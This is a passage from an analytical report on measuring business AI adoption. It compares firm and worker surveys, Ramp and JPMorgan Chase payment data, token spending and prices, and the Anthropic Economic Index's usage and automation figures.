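|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Survey of Business Uncertainty, Atlanta Fed | Telephone recruitment | November 2025 | 1,032 |
| United Kingdom | Decision Maker Panel, Bank of England | Telephone recruitment | Several rounds, the latest in January 2026 | About 2,500 a month |
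| Germany | Online Panel of Firms, Bundesbank | Sample from the business register | January 2026 | About 2,500 |
| Australia | Business Outlook Scenarios Survey, Macquarie University | Approaches to senior finance executives | 1–8 December 2025 | 602 |

Executives in all four countries answered the same questions about AI. The average adoption rate was 69%, with national rates ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States, according to the NBER summary. Text generation with language models was the most common use, at 41% of firms. The American rate equals the Atlanta Fed's employment-weighted figure, which suggests that the study weights firms by employment in the other countries too. If so, "69% of firms" means that firms employing about 69% of workers use AI. The American rate with equal weights is also about 69%, but only by coincidence.

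The researchers surveyed executives again between May and July 2026 and added Canada, Mexico and South Africa. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, American firms had the highest adoption, and Mexican and South African firms the lowest. On balance, only 4% of firms expected to start using AI within three years. In most of the countries, executives expected the number of firms using generative AI to fall.

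If the executives are right, adoption by this measure is already close to its maximum, and we will learn little about AI's progress from later rounds of the survey, even if firms come to use AI far more. But the executives were predicting demand for products that mostly don't exist yet.

### Consultancy and bank surveys

The highest adoption rates come from organisations that survey their own contacts or other volunteers. The 2026 survey by McKinsey, a consultancy, had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, and nearly nine in ten said their organisations used AI. Yotzov and colleagues cite McKinsey's 2025 survey, in which 88% reported use in at least one business function. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its programme for small businesses, and 86% used AI.

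A panel is self-selected when its members choose whether to join, and that choice may be related to what the survey measures. A manager whose company has just introduced AI has more to say in a survey about AI than one whose company has not. Suppose that 70% of firms use AI and that users are three times as likely as non-users to respond. Seven users then respond for every non-user, so the survey gives a rate of 87.5%. It would give the same rate if 50% of firms used AI and users were seven times as likely to respond, so readers can't tell from the answers alone which is true.

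Neither a bigger sample nor weighting by country, industry or size would reliably remove this bias. McKinsey's sample also averages fewer than 18 respondents per country, which is too few to conclude much about any one country.

Self-selected panels are better at showing changes in adoption than its level. Suppose users remain three times as likely as non-users to respond while true adoption rises from 50% to 70%. The measured rate then rises from 75% to 87.5%. The panel correctly shows an increase, but understates it as 12.5 points instead of 20 because the measured rate started closer to 100%.

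Expressing the results as odds, the number of users for each non-user, removes the distortion. The true odds rise from 1 to 2.33 and the measured odds from 3 to 7, so both multiply by 2.33. An analyst with two rounds of such a survey can therefore estimate how fast the odds of adoption are growing among the kind of firm that responds, without knowing the true rate in either year.

This works only if users' likelihood of responding, relative to non-users', stays the same. If true adoption stayed at 50% while users went from three times to seven times as likely as non-users to respond, the measured rate would also rise from 75% to 87.5%. That could happen as managers become proud to report using AI. A survey that returns to the same respondents is less prone to this bias than one that recruits new ones each year, though it can still lose the less interested ones.

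Goldman Sachs's respondents selected themselves twice, first by joining a business programme and then by answering the survey. But selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the survey's 86% and the Census Bureau's 21% to 24% for firms with fewer than 50 employees. For selection alone to turn 23% into 86%, small firms that use AI would have to be about twenty times as likely as other small firms to be among the respondents. Some of the gap probably comes from differences in what the two surveys count as using AI.

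## Why the surveys report such different rates

Crane, Green and Soto (2025), in *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*, reviewed 16 surveys and found AI adoption rates from 5% to about 40% as of mid-2024. Surveys of firms covered that whole range, while surveys of workers ranged from 20% to 40%. Crane, Green and Soto attributed part of the spread to measurement, but thought it more important that all the surveys with several readings pointed to rapid growth.

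The disagreement has since grown. Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. In Britain alone, an official survey put adoption at 9% of firms in 2023, and the Institute of Directors put it at 49% in 2025. Actual growth in adoption explains only part of that 40-point difference, because the rate in Britain's official fortnightly survey rose by 14 points over roughly the same period.

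In late 2025, American surveys found AI in use at 18% of firms, by 41% of workers, and at firms employing 78% of the workforce. Allen thinks these figures differ probably mostly because the surveys count different units and draw different samples. Wording, respondents' knowledge and social pressure may also contribute. The published rates by firm size make it possible to check how much of the difference his main explanation accounts for.

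### Counting firms and counting people

An employment-weighted rate counts every worker at a firm that uses AI, even if only a few of them use it. This rate should therefore be at least as high as the share of workers who use AI themselves, provided that firms count their employees' use as use by the firm.

The share of firms that use AI will be much higher than the share of workers who do if only a few people in each firm use it, which seems to be common. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, reported in 2026 that more than 60% of service firms and about half of manufacturers in its region used AI, but that a small share of their workers accounted for most of the use.

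The Atlanta Fed's executive survey fits this pattern. Its employment-weighted rate for language models was 54%, 13 points above the share of workers who used generative AI for their jobs. Allen attributes a good part of that gap to counting whole firms.

The BTOS rate is lower than the worker survey would suggest. Weighted by employment, it was 32% in the winter of 2025–26, nine points below the share of workers who said they used generative AI, and below even the 35% who had used it in the previous week. The worker survey includes government employees and self-employed people, whom the BTOS leaves out, but they would have to use AI far more than everyone else to account for the difference. More likely, many firms whose staff use AI answered "no", or at least one of the two samples is unrepresentative.

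### How much weighting explains

The table shows how the same answers produce two national rates. The shares of firms and employment come from Allen. The AI rates for the two largest groups come from the U.S. Census Bureau's survey round that ended on 3 May 2026, which put the national rate at 19.8%. The 25% for firms with 50 to 99 employees is an assumption, and the rate for the smallest group is set so that the total comes to 19.8%.

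| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI | Points added to the firm-weighted rate | Points added to the employment-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 19.3% | 18.3 | 5.1 |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 25% (assumed) | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 32% | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37% | 0.3 | 20.8 |
| **All firms** | 100% | 100% | | **19.8%** | **30.9%** |

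Each group adds its AI adoption rate multiplied by its share of firms or employment. Companies with 250 or more employees have an adoption rate of 37% and make up 0.9% of firms and 56.2% of employment. They therefore add 0.3 points to the firm-weighted rate and 20.8 points to the employment-weighted rate, or two thirds of the latter. The assumed rate for the second group makes little difference, since any value between 20% and 32% gives an employment-weighted rate of about 31%. With the averages for early October 2026, the same calculation gives about 23% of firms and 34% of employment.

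The 32% in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* is slightly higher than the table's result, even though it dates from the winter, when fewer firms used AI. A likely reason is that the table treats all companies with 250 or more employees alike. In the Census paper, 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI, and these firms count for more when each firm is weighted by its own number of employees.

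Allen's explanation therefore accounts for a much larger share of the BTOS's gap with the worker survey than of its gap with the executive survey. Weighting by employment raises the BTOS rate from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of the 23 points between it and the worker survey, but only 14 of the 60 points between it and the executives' 78%. Even if every company with 250 or more employees used AI and the other rates in the table stayed the same, the employment-weighted rate would be only 66%.

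When each firm is counted equally, 69.4% of the executive survey's sample used AI. According to Allen, firms with fewer than 50 employees and those with 50 to 99 had similar rates, and together they made up 53% of the sample. Even if every larger firm used AI, about 42% of these smaller firms would also have to use it to reach 69.4%. In the BTOS, the rate among firms with fewer than 100 employees was about 18% at the time. So firms of similar size were more than twice as likely to report AI use to the Atlanta Fed as to the Census Bureau, and size can't explain that gap.

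British figures show the same pattern. In June 2026 the ONS, Britain's statistics office, found that 35% of firms with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology, as did 49% of those with 250 or more. About half a year earlier, the Bank of England's panel of executives, which also covers firms with ten or more employees, had put the rate at 71%. Unless the very biggest companies use AI far more than other large ones, weighting the official figures by employment would give a rate below 49%, leaving at least 22 points of the gap unexplained.

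### What counts as use

Surveys count more AI users when they ask a broader question, as the Census Bureau's did when it stopped asking only about producing goods or services. Allen suspects that the new BTOS wording still leads some firms to report only substantial use. The original question was deliberately conservative, and firms may interpret the new one just as narrowly. For example, an owner who used a chatbot to polish two emails last week could reasonably answer yes or no.

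A stricter definition of AI use can produce a low rate even among very large companies. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that only 21% of the large American companies in that stock index were serious users in 2025. Of the companies in the index, 11% had integrated AI deeply into their business processes, and another 10% used it to produce goods or deliver services. The share using any AI at all was much higher.

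Respondents also can't report using AI if they don't recognise it. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, points out that people may not know their specialised software contains machine learning. He adds that technical definitions confuse ordinary respondents, while vague ones can make counts too high or too low. People's idea of what AI means also changes as the technology does, so the same question may not measure the same thing in 2023 and 2026.

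Listing technologies one by one can remind respondents of AI uses they would otherwise overlook. A factory manager who is asked about AI may not think of the camera that checks parts for defects, but may tick "image processing with machine learning". The Atlanta Fed gave executives seven such categories, while the BTOS has a single question with a few examples. This difference probably explains some of the gap between 32% and 78%, but nobody has given the same firms both versions.

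The British comparison suggests that the list of technologies in a survey can't explain the whole gap. The ONS asks about almost the same technologies as the Bank of England's panel does, including language models, visual content creation, robotics and two kinds of machine learning, yet it finds far fewer users. The ONS suggests that lower estimates capture direct use by workers or particular functions, while higher ones reflect a top-down view of whether a firm uses any AI. That distinction doesn't explain the difference between these two surveys very well, because the ONS also counts a firm that uses just one technology. Differences in which firms take part and who answers for them are more plausible causes.

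Small differences in scope also affect the rates reported for workers. The ONS found that 55% of employed and self-employed people in Britain used AI for "work or education" in May and June 2026. YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI* reports that 32% use it for their current job. A worker who uses a chatbot only for an evening course would count in the first figure but not the second, though the surveys differ in other ways too.

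### The puzzle of European and American firms

Worker surveys show more AI use in the United States than in Europe, but firm surveys used to show the opposite. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin, Deming et al., 2026) argues that the firm surveys were misleading because they asked different questions. European firms report whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies for any business purpose, while American firms, until November 2025, reported only use in production.

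The European survey also asks what firms use AI for, so the economists could measure how much a question about production alone would miss. Among AI-using firms in the EU, 35% used it for marketing and sales, 31% for organising business processes, 23% for accounting and 21% for production. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose was on average five times the share using it for production.

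They then applied the European relationship to the United States. About 7% of American firms used AI in production in the first quarter of 2025, which implied that about 34% used it for some purpose. That would have put the United States level with the Netherlands, one of Europe's leaders. By October the production rate had reached 10%, and the same method implied overall use of 45.4%. When the Census Bureau introduced its broader question a few weeks later, 17% of firms said yes.

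The new wording raised the rate substantially, as the economists expected, but the rate was still far below what their method implied. One of the two reasons they consider for the shortfall is that the European survey leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees. But when they removed those firms from the BTOS, the rate hardly changed. That fits Allen's finding that firms with one to four employees use AI about as often as other firms with fewer than 20 employees.

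Their other explanation is that more firms say yes when shown a list of eight technologies than when asked a single general question. The evidence for this is indirect, because neither of the Census Bureau's two AI supplements reproduced the European questionnaire. Both supplements, one with more technologies and the other with more business functions, found higher rates than the regular question. In the second, 23% of firms had workers who used AI in their tasks, still well below 34%. A proper test would randomly split one American sample in half and give each half a different questionnaire.

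Another possibility is that the projection was too high because American firms didn't take the old question literally. If they had, the rise from 10% to 17% would mean that nearly 60% of AI-using firms used it in production. Yet in the second supplement, only 52% of AI-using firms used it for sales and marketing, the most common function, and production was among the least common. Many firms had probably counted other work, such as writing reports for clients, as producing a service. In that case, the old American rate already included uses that the European survey puts in other categories, and multiplying it by five counted them again. This argument would be weaker if the supplement led firms to think of "production" as factory work, which it may have done.

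The St. Louis Fed economists conclude that the gap between American workers' and firms' AI adoption was mostly an illusion. The new question explains only part of the gap, since 17% is still less than half the share of workers using AI. Weighting firms by employment closes most of the rest. The economists are right to criticize several early papers for treating BTOS rates of 5% to 7% as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms. A forecaster who relied on those rates would have missed most use of AI in marketing, accounting and administration.

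### Who answers, and what they know

The person who fills in the form may not know whether the firm uses AI. But even if the 10% to 11% of BTOS respondents who chose "do not know" in late 2025 had all worked for firms that used AI, the rate would have been about 29% instead of 18%, so Allen is right that respondents' lack of knowledge can't be the main cause of the differences. He cites earlier Census research which found that most poorly informed respondents choose "do not know". Still, a bookkeeper who has never heard about the marketing team's chatbot may answer "no", and nobody can count such errors from the replies.

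Survey respondents at large companies are probably less aware of all the AI use in their company, because no single person sees every department's work. The ONS found that larger businesses were much more likely to be unsure how extensively they used AI and how many of their employees used it. If large firms also miss some use altogether, the error will affect the employment-weighted rate far more than the rate that counts every firm equally.

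Staff may also use AI without telling anyone. Allen cites workplace surveys from 2023 and 2024 in which a good deal of AI use happened without the knowledge or approval of managers or IT departments. He doubts that this still explains much, because executives now report such high adoption. His argument is reasonable for the gap between workers and executives, but it hardly applies to the BTOS, where far fewer firms report AI use and the person answering need not be an executive.

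The second BTOS supplement shows that some staff use goes uncounted even when the respondent knows about it. Firms whose workers used AI in their tasks employed 41% of the workforce, and firms that used it in a business function employed 32%. So firms with at least 9% of employment reported that their workers used AI but did not report using it in any business function. They may have considered it the workers' own use rather than the firm's. Including these firms still leaves the BTOS figure 37 points below the executives' figure.

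In Britain, according to YouGov, only 25% of workers who use AI say they do so because their employer requires it. Other workers' employers may permit or encourage AI without requiring it. For impact timelines, it matters more whether such use changes how the firm works. Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Low Barriers, High Stakes* that widespread informal use can coexist with small productivity effects when firms haven't made the investments and organisational changes that should accompany it. A worker survey can therefore accurately measure how many people use AI and still lead a forecaster to overestimate its economic effects.

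Respondents may also give the answer they think others want, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Allen suggests that this bias has reversed direction. When ChatGPT was new and companies worried about data leaks, managers and staff had reason to play down their use. Now senior leaders may feel pressure to show that they are using AI to become more efficient. If so, surveys have exaggerated growth as well as the current level. For example, if true adoption rose from 30% to 50%, but the first survey was five points too low and the second five points too high, the measured rate would rise from 25% to 55%, a gain of 30 points instead of 20.

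Allen sees a possible sign of this in the different expectations of executives and employees. Executives predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees predicted a rise of 0.5%. This is weak evidence, because the two groups may simply disagree. About nine in ten of the same executives also reported that AI had not yet affected employment or productivity. Executives who wanted to impress the Atlanta Fed would presumably have claimed some benefits. Still, it is easier to say that a firm uses AI than to invent a productivity gain, so pressure to report AI use could have raised the adoption rate without affecting the other answers. Allen calls for more research.

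Finally, the firms that respond may differ from other firms of the same size. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, the British Chambers of Commerce found in 2026 that 54% of the firms it surveyed used AI, and about 94% of those firms were small or medium-sized. That rate is higher than the ONS rate even for companies with 250 or more employees, so the mix of firm sizes can't explain the difference. Businesses that join a chamber of commerce and answer its questions about AI are probably keener on the technology than most.

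The evidence doesn't show exactly how much of the remaining gap between the American surveys comes from wording, knowledge, social pressure or self-selection, because the surveys differ in all four at once.

### Which measure answers which question

Allen recommends choosing a survey based on the question one wants to answer. The table applies his advice to the main American measures and adds questions that forecasters are likely to ask.

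| Question | Best available measure | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| How many US businesses use AI? | BTOS, every firm counted equally | 25.0%, two weeks to 1 November 2026 |
| How many US workers have an employer that uses AI? | Employment-weighted BTOS as a cautious estimate, the Atlanta Fed's executive survey as an upper bound | 32%, winter 2025–26; 78%, November 2025 |
| How many US workers use generative AI for their jobs? | Real-Time Population Survey | 45.2%, second quarter of 2026 |
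| How fast is adoption growing among US firms? | BTOS rounds with the same wording, preferably averaged | From 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 |
| Do Americans use AI at work more than Europeans? | Worker surveys, because the firm surveys ask different questions | 43% in the US in early 2026, about 36% in Britain, as cited by the ONS |
| How many very large US companies use AI in their core work? | *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* | 21%, 2025 |
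| How much of the economy's work involves AI? | None of these adoption rates; hours of use, spending and model traffic come closer | |

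## What payment records show about who buys AI and how much

Payment records, unlike survey answers, don't depend on who fills in a questionnaire or how that person understands the word "use". The best-known payment data on AI come from Ramp, a New York company that issues corporate cards and sells bill-payment software. Since 2025, its economists have used customers' transactions to estimate how many American businesses buy AI.

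### How Ramp counts adopters

The Ramp AI Index covers more than 85,000 businesses. Ramp extracts merchants' names and individual items from the receipts and bills customers upload, and counts a firm as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product or service. According to TechInformed, AI spending includes subscriptions to language models and coding agents (programs that write software with limited supervision), tokens bought through an API (a direct connection between a firm's software and a model), and rented computing power.

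A law firm with one $20 subscription therefore counts the same as a software company that spends $1 million a month. Taken literally, the definition also leaves out a firm that pays annually during the months between its bills.

Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026) put adoption at 50.4% in March 2026. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), a monthly update by Ramp's lead economist, gives the newest figure, 56.8% for October. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Ramp announced changes in how it tracks vendors (*How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*). In the current version of the data, adoption rose by 12.1 points in the year to September, or about one point a month.

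Adoption among Ramp's customers rose by a full point in October, after gains of 0.4 points in August and 0.6 in September. Ramp Economics Lab had suggested after the two smaller gains that adoption was near the top of its S-curve, which now looks premature. Growth in the BTOS rate had also sped up by the autumn, so if adoption is close to a ceiling, that ceiling is more likely to apply to Ramp's customers than to American firms in general.

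### Who is in the sample

Ramp's data show that more than half of its customers paid for AI. Its spring report made that claim about all US businesses, which the data don't support, and *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, repeated it in October. The BTOS rate in March was 18.9%.

Ramp acknowledges that its customers are larger, faster-growing and keener on technology than typical American firms. Software startups make up less than 10% of them, and the largest groups also include professional services, health care, manufacturing and construction. But a construction firm that chooses a new financial platform is probably more willing than other construction firms to try AI, a criticism Ramp (2025) called fair when it launched the index.

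Ramp publishes rates by size and sector so that researchers can apply their own weights, but this helps only a little. In September 2026, 50.0% of small firms and 65.7% of large ones paid for AI, so no weighting by size could bring the national rate below 50%. The sector rates Ramp reports ranged from 79.9% in information down to 33.0% in hotels and restaurants, which was still well above the national BTOS rate.

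Payment data from JPMorgan Chase, a bank with a much broader range of small customers, show far lower rates. The bank's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) followed 4.6 million firms from 2019 to 2025, and its *Small Business Pulse* (2026) counted payments on its business credit cards.

| Source and firms covered | What counts | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp, small businesses | Any payment for AI in August 2026 | 49.5% |
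| Chase, small businesses with card spending | A card payment for AI in July 2026 | about 16% |
| JPMorganChase, small firms with employees | Any payment for AI up to December 2025 | 26.1% |
| JPMorganChase, small firms without employees | Same | 15.3% |

The 26.1% is a generous count because it includes any firm that paid for AI once in 2021 and never again. Yet Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* gave a rate of 46.6% for December 2025 alone. Some of the gap could arise because the bank can miss payments that its customers make through other companies, and because Ramp's figure includes large firms. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that much of Ramp's high rate reflects who its customers are.

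Payment data also miss AI that firms use without a separate bill. In a July 2026 Chase survey of about 700 small-business owners, 83% said they used AI, including features inside other software. Even if the survey overstates use, the gap between 83% and 16% suggests that many small businesses rely on free or bundled tools. Ramp can't see the use of free chatbots or employees' personal accounts, and it says it probably undercounts firms that get Google's Gemini as part of an office software plan.

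Ramp's rate is therefore probably higher than the share of American firms that pay for AI and lower than the share of Ramp's own customers that use it. These are errors in estimating two different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

Ramp also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it gains when companies believe that their AI bills are large and hard to control. When it raised money in June 2026, Ramp (2026) described tokens as the fastest-growing cost in business and promoted its software for managing them. According to Payments Dive, Ramp began selling a router in August that sends simple tasks to cheaper models. Ramp's economists have also published results that are unfavorable to AI developers, such as weak spending on the most expensive models, but those results suit Ramp, which helps customers switch to cheaper ones.

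### A few firms do most of the spending

Kharazian reports that in October 2026 the median firm spent $16.32 per employee per month on AI, less than the price of a basic chatbot subscription. The median was $801 among the top 10% of firms and about $10,200 among the top 1%, or 625 times the overall median.

These figures exclude the 43% of Ramp's customers that don't pay for AI. If those customers were included, the median firm would be one that ranks only about 12% of the way up from the bottom among paying firms, so the typical Ramp customer spends less than $16.32 per employee.

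At the top, $10,200 per employee per month comes to about $122,000 a year, as much as many salaries. Employees may not use that much AI themselves, because the per-employee figures combine AI that helps staff with their own work and AI that a company provides to its customers. For example, if a ten-person startup sells a chatbot that answers hotel guests' questions, Ramp divides the startup's bill for those answers by ten, even though the guests are the ones using the model.

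The top figure also changes as Ramp revises its data. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* first gave $7,400 for July 2026. A month later, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) raised it to $7,976 after more transactions came in, and by October it was $9,873 because Ramp had added new AI vendors. The October figure is a third higher than the first, so comparing figures from different releases can be badly misleading.

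Total spending is just as lopsided. In Ramp's data, 1% of firms account for about 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and on average each spends about 400 times as much as a firm in the other 99%. Total spending would rise by 20% if the top 1% spent 25% more, or if all the other firms doubled their spending, so we can infer very little about the typical firm from growth in the total.

Kharazian describes the biggest spenders as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. A shortage of venture capital could force many of them to cut their AI budgets at once, even if the models remained just as useful.

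Within firms, most AI spending goes to software development. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support came next with 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. That increase may reflect companies introducing customer service chatbots, but the department data are new, so a few large customers or a change in classification could have caused some of it.

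Ramp argues that its customers show where other businesses are heading. That may prove right about whether businesses use AI at all, but there is little support for it so far in the data on how much they spend. Kharazian himself warns that heavy AI spending isn't spreading beyond the sectors where it began, and that growth is slow at the median firm and in the top 10%. A forecaster who treats the top 1% as a preview of the whole economy assumes that other departments will come to use AI as heavily as engineers do.

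### Why spending is a poor measure of use

A firm's AI bill is the number of tokens it buys multiplied by the average price per token. In Ramp's data, that price fell by 41% in about six months, from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in early September. The table applies those prices to a hypothetical insurer that uses a model to read claims.

| | Tokens a month | Price per million tokens | Monthly bill |
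|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1 billion | $1.15 | $1,150 |
| September, if it spends the same | 1.69 billion | $0.68 | $1,150 |
| September, if it uses the same number of tokens | 1 billion | $0.68 | $680 |

In the second row, the insurer uses 69% more tokens without spending any more. In the third, its bill falls by 41% although it uses AI as much as before. Someone who saw only the bills would conclude that its use of AI had stopped growing in the second row and fallen sharply in the third.

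Similarly, Ramp's customers barely increased their spending on tokens in August and September 2026, while their token use kept rising. In the week ending 23 October, they used 37.1% more tokens than four weeks earlier but spent only 8.9% more.

The average price per token falls when developers cut their prices and when customers switch to cheaper models. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported both, including an 80% cut by OpenAI for one of its smaller models. How to interpret growth in tokens depends on the balance between the two. Vercel, which gives software developers access to many models through a single service, found that its customers bought 59% more tokens in July 2026 and spent 37% more. The average price fell by 13.6%, entirely because customers changed which models they used.

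Token counts can therefore overstate growth, just as spending can understate it. If the insurer starts using a small, cheap model to sort millions of routine emails, its token count may rise sharply while its most valuable uses of AI stay the same.

Firms also don't necessarily buy the most capable model. About a month after Anthropic released Fable 5, which Ramp considered the best model on the market, it accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. Ramp concluded that the extra performance wasn't worth the price to most customers. Payment data are a poor guide to what the best systems can do, because they mostly reflect which models firms consider good value.

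These token figures cover only customers who connect their AI accounts to Ramp's token management software, a smaller sample than the one used for the adoption rate. Ramp says this group is somewhat more focused on technology than the full sample. It doesn't consider the group representative of its customers' total AI spending, although it finds similar trends in both.

### The weekend test

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little or no human input, can work at any hour. If companies were leaving more and more work to unattended agents, token use should be spreading more evenly across the week. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens and Kharazian, 2026) checks for this pattern.

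Stevens and Kharazian found that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its 6.5% share of card transactions. If use were spread evenly across the week, Sunday's share would be 14.3%. They conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

The result is hard to reconcile with claims that many companies already run software factories in which agents write code around the clock. But it is weaker evidence about how much work agents do overall. If an employee gives an agent a task on Tuesday morning and doesn't look at it until the evening, the agent works alone for hours, but all its tokens count as weekday use. An agent that answers customers' emails without supervision will also be busiest when customers write, which for many businesses is during the week.

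Weekend use may have grown even though its share fell. If a company's weekly total rises from 100 million tokens to 200 million while its Sunday use rises from 9.8 million to 12.6 million, Sunday's share falls from 9.8% to 6.3%. Unattended work could therefore have grown, but more slowly than weekday work.

The comparison with card payments is also questionable. If people's own AI use followed the same weekly pattern as card payments, and unattended agents worked equally on all seven days, agents would have accounted for about 42% of tokens in late 2025 and none by the summer of 2026. Unattended agents are very unlikely to have disappeared within a year, so the pattern of human use or the mix of companies probably changed. The note doesn't describe its sample. If the figures come from Ramp's token management software, which Ramp introduced only in mid-2026, the companies with data for 2025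 may have been unusual.

The card benchmark may also be too high, since card spending includes weekend travel and automatic renewals as well as office work. If only 3% of people's own AI use fell on a Sunday, a Sunday share of 6.3% of all tokens would mean that unattended agents accounted for about 29% of tokens.

Other data suggest that agents account for much of AI use. OpenRouter passes requests from applications to many different models, and PPC Land cites its figures showing that agents used nearly five times as many tokens as human users. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, stored text that a model reuses across requests, so the token count greatly overstates how much new work the agents did. OpenRouter's figures are compatible with Ramp's, because agents can use most of the tokens even if people decide when to start them.

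## What model traffic shows about how AI is used

Payment records can show that an insurer bought a billion tokens, but not whether its staff used them to write claims letters or plan holidays. The developer that sold the tokens can find out from the traffic. Anthropic does this in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, with data going back to December 2024.

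### How a usage index is made

Anthropic samples conversations, has one of its models label each one, and publishes only totals. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) used a million conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat app, and matched each one to a task in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the work they involve.

If a claims handler pastes in a rejection letter and asks Claude to make it sound kinder, the labelling model might classify the conversation as an office task, such as drafting correspondence, and record that the handler delegated the job. Readers of the report see only that office and administrative tasks made up about 8% of conversations.

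The occupation label describes the task rather than the person. If a student asks Claude to fix a program, the conversation counts as software work. When Anthropic linked sessions to a survey of users in spring 2026, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Managers evidently use Claude mostly for things other than managing, so a breakdown of traffic by occupation can't replace a survey of workers.

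Every report before June 2026 used about a week of traffic, so the timing of that week also affected the results. Coursework fell from 19% of chat conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. Anthropic now samples conversations every day. As of mid-November 2026, it had last updated the index on 26 June.

### Comparing states and countries

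To compare places of different sizes, Appel and colleagues calculate an index by dividing an area's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population (people aged 15 to 64). An index of 1 means the two shares are equal. In August 2025, California accounted for 25.3% of American use and had an index of 2.13, which implies that it had about 11.9% of the country's working-age people (25.3 ÷ 2.13). The District of Columbia and Utah ranked higher, at 3.82 and 3.78.

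The same calculation for countries gave an index of 7.0 for Israel, 3.62 for the United States and 0.27 for India. On average, a country with 1% more output per working-age person had an index about 0.7% higher.

Use became more even across American states in the autumn of 2025. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every state has the same index and rises with inequality, fell from 0.37 in August to 0.32 in November. In January, Anthropic (2026) fitted a model in which each state's distance from an index of 1, on a log scale, shrinks by the same proportion every quarter. About 77% of the distance remained after three months, so it would halve every eight months, and a state that starts at 2 would fall to about 1.1 in two years. Anthropic estimated that all states would reach roughly equal use per person in two to five years.

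With data from February 2026 added, Anthropic (2026) lengthened that estimate to five to nine years. Some of the early convergence may have been temporary. A state with unusually heavy use in August would probably have fallen back by November anyway, and one quarter of data is too little to distinguish such swings from a lasting trend. Across countries, meanwhile, use became more concentrated. The 20 countries with the highest use per person increased their share of population-adjusted use from 45% to 48% between November and February.

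The index is a poor guide to how much people use AI, because it only compares places with one another. If everyone in America doubled their use of Claude, no state's index would change. Every state could reach 1 whether the average worker used Claude for ten minutes a week or ten hours.

### Handing over a task or working on it together

Anthropic sorts conversations into five styles of use. It groups these into automation, where the user hands over a task, and augmentation, where the user and the model work on it together.

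| Style | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | "Translate this document" |
| Feedback loop | Automation | "Edit this email", then "make it more casual" |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | A user and Claude redraft a report section by section |
| Learning | Augmentation | "How does reinsurance work?" |
| Validation | Augmentation | "Check my reasoning in this memo" |

A feedback loop can look a lot like task iteration, but the two belong to different groups. The next table shows the results for Claude.ai. Its rows don't quite add up to 100% because a few conversations fit neither group.

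| Conversations from | Automation | Augmentation | Directive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% |

In August 2025 automation overtook augmentation for the first time, mainly because many more users were giving Claude a whole task and taking the result. Anthropic suggested that users were coming to trust the model more. Augmentation was back above half by November, and it rose slightly again in February 2026.

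These figures depend partly on which model classifies the conversations. When Appel and colleagues relabelled the August conversations with the older model used for their previous report, automation came to 45% instead of 49%, a difference as large as the fall in automation between August and November. But directive use rose whichever model did the labelling, so at least some of the increase since the first report is probably real.

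The automation share also depends on the mix of users. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were 8.7 points less likely to simply hand Claude an instruction, according to *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* in The Decoder. A wave of new users could therefore raise the automation share even if nobody's habits changed. The finding also contradicted Anthropic's earlier guess that experienced users would delegate more.

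Work that moves to another product can have the opposite effect. Suppose 490 of 1,000 chats are automated, and 100 of those move to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The automated share of the remaining chats falls from 49% to 43%, even though people delegate as much as before. Coding did move out of the chat app in this period, but that can explain only part of the November fall, because Anthropic found the shift towards augmentation across many kinds of work. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as memory and file creation, had encouraged people to collaborate more.

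For these reasons, the automation share in chat is a weak measure of what models can do. The share fell in the autumn of 2025 even though Claude's models were still improving.

Anthropic's API customers, mostly businesses and developers, delegate much more. In August 2025, 77% of the API traffic that Anthropic sampled was automation and 12% was augmentation. These are shares of traffic, not of customers, so a few companies that send millions of automated requests can dominate them. The figures are also out of date, since Anthropic reported in March 2026 that automation in API traffic had "decreased sharply". By then Claude Code made up a large part of that traffic, and programmers often guide it as it works, which may have lowered the automated share. Claude Code also splits a job into many small requests that Anthropic labels as separate tasks, so the later figures aren't fully comparable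 with the earlier ones.

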